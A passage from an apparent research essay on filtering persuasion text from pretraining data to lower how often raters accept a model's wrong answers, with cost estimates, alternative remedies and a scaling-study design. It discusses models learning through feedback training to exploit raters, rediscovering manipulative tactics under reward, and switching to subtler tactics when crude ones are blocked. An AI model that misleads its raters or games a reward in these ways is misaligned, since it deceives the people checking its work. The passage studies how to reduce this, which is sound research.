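Towards the bottom right, the required reductions are too small to measure. Telling 65% from 64.8% would take about 900,000 wrong outputs from each model. A developer who needs such a small reduction can't wait for proof that the filter just breaks even, and has to act on the range of effects that the study leaves plausible. Suppose the estimated reduction is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 13. A developer should filter if it needs a reduction of 2 points, but not if it needs 20. If it needs 4, filtering is the better bet, though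 a larger study might be worth paying for first.

The example also assumes that people accept the model's 9 million correct answers as often as before. If the filter makes the model's writing slightly less convincing and people reject one percentage point more of its correct answers, they will reject another 90,000, which is more than the 80,000 errors the filter prevents. Rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one, since someone may only have to repeat the work, but the developer should still subtract the harm of these rejections from the filter's benefit.

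### What else the money could buy

Most other remedies change feedback training or review, so a developer can try them without pretraining a new model. The clearest example is giving the reward model and the model being trained enough information. Chandna and colleagues' reading model was wrong on 28% of questions with the full passage and about half without it. If raters accept 65% of wrong answers, a model that is wrong half the time gets about 33 wrong answers accepted per 100 questions. A filter that lowers the acceptance rate to 57% reduces this to about 29. The better-informed model would get at most 28 accepted, even if raters accepted every wrong answer. One of these training runs took about 580 GPU-hours, while pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000. But this fix doesn't help a developer whose reward model already sees the passage.

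Giving raters more time is an obvious remedy, but nobody appears to have measured how quickly it lowers the false positive rate. The rate must eventually fall on the reading task, because the gold labels came from readers with no time limit. Wen and colleagues paid at least $1.50 for a three-minute verdict, and their general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons. At that rate, three more minutes per comparison would cost about $58,000 for a dataset of that size. Giving the same extra time to each of the example's 10 million outputs would cost $15 million, over seven times as much as the filter. Improving the judgements used in training is therefore much cheaper than improving every later check, provided the better judgements produce a model that misleads people less.

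AI assistance for raters has the best recent evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They built an AI rater that searched the web, ran it 50 times on each sentence, and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI judged the rest.

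| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The last arrangement made less than half as many errors as a majority vote of people, and it needed people to judge only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

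Seeing search results and quotations improved raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they trusted it too much and did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged. In a later round, more practised raters scored 82.7% on their own. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. These raters also averaged 13 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the earlier round, so extra time may explain some of their improvement.

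Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary chatbot answers. They didn't train a model to win these raters' approval, so the results don't show how accurate the combination would be against a model that had learned its weaknesses.

Adding examples of honest conduct may be the cheapest change to the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did, but similar documents had little effect on open conversation in OpenAI's replication. Nobody has tested whether training a model on such documents leads people to accept fewer of its wrong answers.

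None of these remedies has a measured effect on the false positive rate comparable with a filter's 8-point reduction. I still don't expect filtering to be the cheapest first step, because the alternatives cost less to try and two of them have already produced large gains in accuracy. They would also leave fewer errors for a filter to prevent. If better review halved the false positive rate to about 32%, a filter with the same proportional effect would remove only 4 points, and the break-even harm in the example would rise from $25 to $50 per error. A filtering study should therefore include an arm with an unfiltered model, a well-informed reward model and assisted raters, since adding this arm requires no extra pretraining.

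### One catastrophic error

Some people would accept a filter with a very small effect because a single accepted error could be catastrophic, such as one in software that controls a power grid. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model's error of this kind will ever reach a human reviewer, and that accepting it would cost $10 billion. Lowering the reviewer's chance of accepting it from 65% to 57% is then worth $8 million, four times the cost of the filter in the example. The argument is sound if the reduction applies to such errors, but a study of reading questions provides little evidence about how engineers review control software.

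The argument is also weaker when dangerous errors are common. If a model produces ten such errors and reviewers judge each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is above 99.9% with or without the filter. A developer who expects several errors needs a far better check than a reviewer who accepts 57% of them.

On the other hand, a partial reduction might make developers careless. If a developer responds to the 8-point improvement by leaving 19% of outputs unchecked, about 65% of wrong outputs will get through again. Measures other than the false positive rate make this mistake easier. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model can use far fewer manipulative cues without clearly changing fewer minds, so a developer who counts cues might relax the checks when nothing has improved.

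The errors that remain may also be worse. Blocking one tactic can lead a model to use another, as it did with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. If a filter removes the crude tactics and leaves the subtle ones, the remaining errors may take longer to discover and do more damage. In the example, the benefit disappears if these errors do 14% more harm on average.

Rathi and Radford broadly favour filtering but argue that it shouldn't be a model's only safeguard. They also consider it hard to get right for knowledge that has both good and bad uses, as persuasion knowledge does. A developer who adopts a persuasion filter should keep the existing level of review, and measure both how many errors people still accept and how much harm those errors do.

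## Would a result from small models hold for large ones?

A developer considering a filter for a $50 million model would have to rely on tests with much smaller models, because a fair comparison takes several pretraining runs per arm. But the filter's effect may change with model size. When researchers filtered out medical text, the effect grew with model size by one measure and stayed flat by another, but the effect of filtering out persuasion text could shrink.

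### Medicine at several sizes

Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They summarised the effect of filtering as a "compute slowdown" of $C/C_0$, where $C$ is the compute used to train a filtered model and $C_0$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well. They read $C_0$ off a line of the unfiltered models' loss against compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering.

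Both figures rose with size, because the filtered models' loss fell more slowly as compute increased. If the unfiltered models' loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered models' is $bC^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ smaller than $\alpha$, then

$$\frac{C}{C_0}=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\gamma/\alpha}.$$

If $\gamma$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

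The differences in loss are less dramatic than these slowdowns. With the invented $\alpha$ of 0.05 used earlier, a slowdown of 30 means a loss about 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 means one about 56% higher. The 7,000 figure is also rougher, because it seems to involve extending the unfiltered line to models smaller than any in the series. Compute in this kind of training grows with about the square of model size, so the largest model used only roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

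In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering only during the last 60% of training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. An experimenter therefore can't avoid the cost of training a large model from scratch by taking a half-trained one and filtering the rest of its data.

The other measure is how much text a filtered model needs to relearn the subject. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi measured this at four model sizes, for filtering alone and for filtering combined with suppression, which periodically trains the model to predict the removed documents badly.

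| Parameters | Tokens to relearn after filtering | Tokens to relearn after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

With filtering alone, the largest model relearned medicine from slightly less text than the smallest, although it was pretrained on about nine times as much text. Suppression worked better in larger models, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model of each kind at each size and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest. Even for the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

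Relearning matters for persuasion because later training data usually contains some persuasion text. If the same pattern held for persuasion as for medicine, a large filtered model might look far behind an unfiltered one after pretraining and still catch up during fine-tuning as easily as a small filtered model would.

### What the filter leaves behind

Medicine has a great many separate facts, so a model keeps improving as it trains on more medical text. That is probably why the unfiltered models' lead kept growing. Persuasion may take much less text to learn, and a model could learn it partly from text that no annotator would label as persuasion, such as a scene in which a child bargains for a later bedtime. A model can also learn what sways people from their replies in ordinary conversation.

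Larger models usually train on more text, so their training data also contains more of the persuasion text that a filter misses. Suppose that 2% of a corpus is persuasion text, that a filter finds 90% of it, and that models train on 20 tokens per parameter. Suppose also that skill follows the curve $n/(n+k)$ used earlier, where $n$ is the number of persuasion tokens and $k$ is 40 million, a value invented for this example.

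| Model size | Persuasion tokens, unfiltered and filtered | Skill, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 40 million and 4 million | 0.50 and 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 2.8 billion and 280 million | 0.99 and 0.88 |
| 70 billion | 28 billion and 2.8 billion | 1.00 and 0.99 |

The same filter with the same recall has a large effect on the smallest model and almost none on the largest. But if $k$ is 40 billion, the gap in skill grows from 0.06 at 7 billion parameters to 0.35 at 70 billion, much as it did for medicine. Nobody knows which value of $k$ is closer to the truth for persuasion, so the filter's effect could either grow or shrink as models get larger.

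Rathi and Radford raise a similar possibility, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. Filtering might become more effective as models grow, then less effective once they are capable enough to learn from the few examples the filter misses or from material they find with a search tool. This is a conjecture, and their largest model was probably too small to test it. Learning through search is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could already use knowledge supplied in a prompt. A model with web access during feedback training could read a guide to closing a sale, follow its advice and be rewarded for it.

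An experimenter could test whether larger models are better at using persuasion knowledge they read by adding a few pages of a persuasion handbook to the prompt at every model size. If the handbook closes the gap in rater exploitation between the filtered and unfiltered models only at the larger sizes, results from small models without web access will overstate how much the filter reduces exploitation by a large model with web access.

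### If persuasion is mostly facts

The best evidence on model size and persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them to take one side. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

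| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pretraining compute | +1.59 |
| A newer GPT-4o instead of an older one, thought to be the same size | +3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies with a reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, possibly due to chance |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |
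| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 |

Persuasiveness increased slowly with model size. The researchers estimated that 100 times as much compute would add 3.19 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had trained in their own ways. A filtering study that compares sizes must therefore give every model the same later training, because differences in that training could hide the trend.

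The results for the Llama models favour the reward account. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations added little, while choosing among replies raised the effect of an eight-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9. Choosing doesn't teach a model anything, so the more persuasive replies were already among a dozen samples, where feedback training could find and reinforce them. Dalmiere and colleagues found roughly the opposite, perhaps because their model was recovering from its training on conspiracy websites.

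Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. Two techniques from the research literature did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. A filter could remove every handbook on both techniques and barely affect these results. The facts would remain in the training data, and larger models usually know more of them, so the share of persuasion that a filter can remove may shrink as models grow.

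In a later study of newer models, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. The same instruction to use information, given to some of the models, had no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people supporting the side it argued for from 20 percentage points to 11. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition, had the strongest positive association.

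Calls to action are common in fundraising letters and campaign emails, which a persuasion filter would target, so the filter may have more to remove than the earlier study suggests. But Chen and colleagues didn't assign these strategies at random, and a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after the other person has started to agree. They also found that the same instruction can help one company's model and harm another's, so an experimenter should compare model sizes within a single family.

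### Rediscovering a tactic through reward

Even if a filter removes a tactic, feedback training might bring it back. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how this depends on the starting point. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to produce a particular line from a film, rewarding only outputs that contained the exact words.

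| Model | Outputs with the line before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The larger Qwen2 model produced the line about 11 times as often as the smaller one at first and learned it almost perfectly, while the smaller one barely improved. If a filter left a manipulative tactic at rates like these in a small and a large model, it would look like a success in the small model and a failure in the large one. Size doesn't guarantee a higher starting rate, though. Qwen3-8B never produced the line and never learned it.

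The kind of reward mattered as well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition mathematics problem in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A reward model trained on human preferences is probably more like the second kind, because it gives every answer a graded score. A wrong answer that is slightly more convincing can score slightly higher, so training can build up a tactic in small steps. A simulated rater that only accepts or rejects answers gives no credit for these small improvements, so it might make a filter look more durable than it is. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, neither reward raised its success rate above 0%, though that training resembles suppression more than filtering.

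*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between having the component skills for a task and sometimes producing a complete solution. Some of the three small models it tested on artificial tasks could perform every component reliably but still failed to learn the combination, because none of their samples contained a complete solution. A modest amount of training on combinations fixed this. The components of a misleading argument, such as quoting a passage, citing a figure and presenting only one side, appear throughout ordinary prose, so a filter would mostly remove examples of people combining them to mislead. A small filtered model might never combine them by chance, while a larger one might do so often enough for training to reinforce it.

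Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit. Reinforcement learning gave their small models new abilities when the models practised on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not when the problems were much harder. A tactic that is much too hard for one model may be only slightly too hard for a larger one.

Feedback training may not need to produce many new strategies anyway. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a model write solutions to mathematics problems and replaced its token with the one its reinforcement-trained version preferred wherever their choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can match strategies already in the pretraining data to different problems. Feedback training might similarly teach a model which ordinary style of argument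 works on which kind of question.

All this evidence comes from mathematics and artificial tasks, and nobody appears to have tested whether a filtered model rediscovers persuasion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a general obstacle to such tests, which is that researchers usually can't tell whether a trained model's new behaviour was absent before, merely rare, or present in the pretraining data. Filtering the corpus and measuring the filter's recall would narrow down these possibilities.

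Qu recommends drawing many samples before reinforcement learning begins, which would suit a filtering study. If a model uses a tactic in 0.3% of its answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Raters couldn't read every answer, but researchers could use the reward model to select the highest-scoring wrong ones for them to judge. If those answers fool raters more often as filtered models get larger, feedback training is more likely to reinforce the tactics in larger models.

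### Too weak to mislead anyone

Very small models cause a different problem, because they may fool nobody with or without a filter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, asked 25,982 Americans for their opinion on a policy, most of them after reading a short message by one of 24 models or by a person. They scored each model out of 3 for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side, and estimated that models scoring 2 or less didn't persuade people. Once they accounted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect on persuasion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the largest of the time.

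Writing a single message on a policy is easier than defending a wrong answer about a 5,000-token story, so the minimum model size for a filtering study may be higher. Rathi and Radford could not use medical exam questions to tell whether filtering had worked on models below 1.8 billion parameters, because even the unfiltered models were too weak.

Weak models can also make a filter misleadingly appear to improve with scale. Suppose a filter removes 40% of the rise in the false positive rate at every model size. If that rise is zero for the smallest model and 20 points for the largest, the measured effect $D$ grows from 0 to 8 points. The experimenter should therefore report the share of the rise removed as well as $D$. For models too small to fool people, planted weaknesses could still show whether filtering delays the appearance of a tactic.

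### A scaling study

A reasonable study would use models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Every filtered model would draw its text from the same filtered corpus, to keep recall the same at every size. The reward model, the questions, the time limit and the feedback training would also stay the same. Adding an arm with a stricter filter (99% recall instead of 90%) at the two smaller sizes would help explain any decline in the benefit. If the benefit fades with size under the looser filter but not under the stricter one, the larger models are probably learning from the text the looser filter missed.

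The experimenter would estimate $D$ at each model size and fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If each estimate has a standard error of $s$, the prediction for a model with ten times the compute of the largest one tested has a standard error of about $1.5s$. At 1,000 times the compute, the standard error is about $2.9s$. Both figures assume that the trend is straight.

With four runs per arm and the invented run-to-run variation of 4 points used earlier, $s$ is at least 2.8. The margin of error at ten times the compute is then about 8 points, as large as the effect assumed earlier. Eight runs per arm reduce $s$ to about 2 and the margin to about 6 points. Pretraining the filtered and unfiltered arms eight times each at all four sizes would take about 570,000 GPU-hours, an estimate scaled from the 20,000 GPU-hours that pretraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model takes. At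 $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost a little over $1.1 million.

The experimenter should state in advance when extrapolation is allowed. A suitable rule has four conditions:

- Feedback training raises the unfiltered model's false positive rate by at least five points at every size.
- A line fitted to the three smaller sizes predicts $D$ at the largest size to within the expected error.
- At the target size, the whole 95% confidence interval for $D$ lies above the smallest reduction that would justify the filter's cost.
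- The target model uses no more than ten times the compute of the largest model tested, and has no source of persuasion text, such as web search, that the tested models lacked.

The second condition is a weak check. When $s$ is 2, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 7 points between the prediction and the result, so the check could miss a drop in the filter's effect from 8 points to 2.

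Predictions up to ten times the compute would also stop well short of frontier models. A 16-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens uses about $3\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, so the rule would allow predictions up to $3\times10^{23}$. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that training took $7.5\times10^{23}$ operations for Llama-3.1-8B and $3.8\times10^{25}$ for Llama-3.1-405B. The 8B model exceeds the limit despite its size because Meta trained it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The study therefore couldn't justify a filter for a frontier model by itself. If the share of the rise that the filter removed fell steadily towards zero as models grew, a developer would have good reason to drop the idea. If that share held steady or increased, the next step would be to pretrain a filtered and an unfiltered model at a much larger size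 and have people judge their wrong answers.
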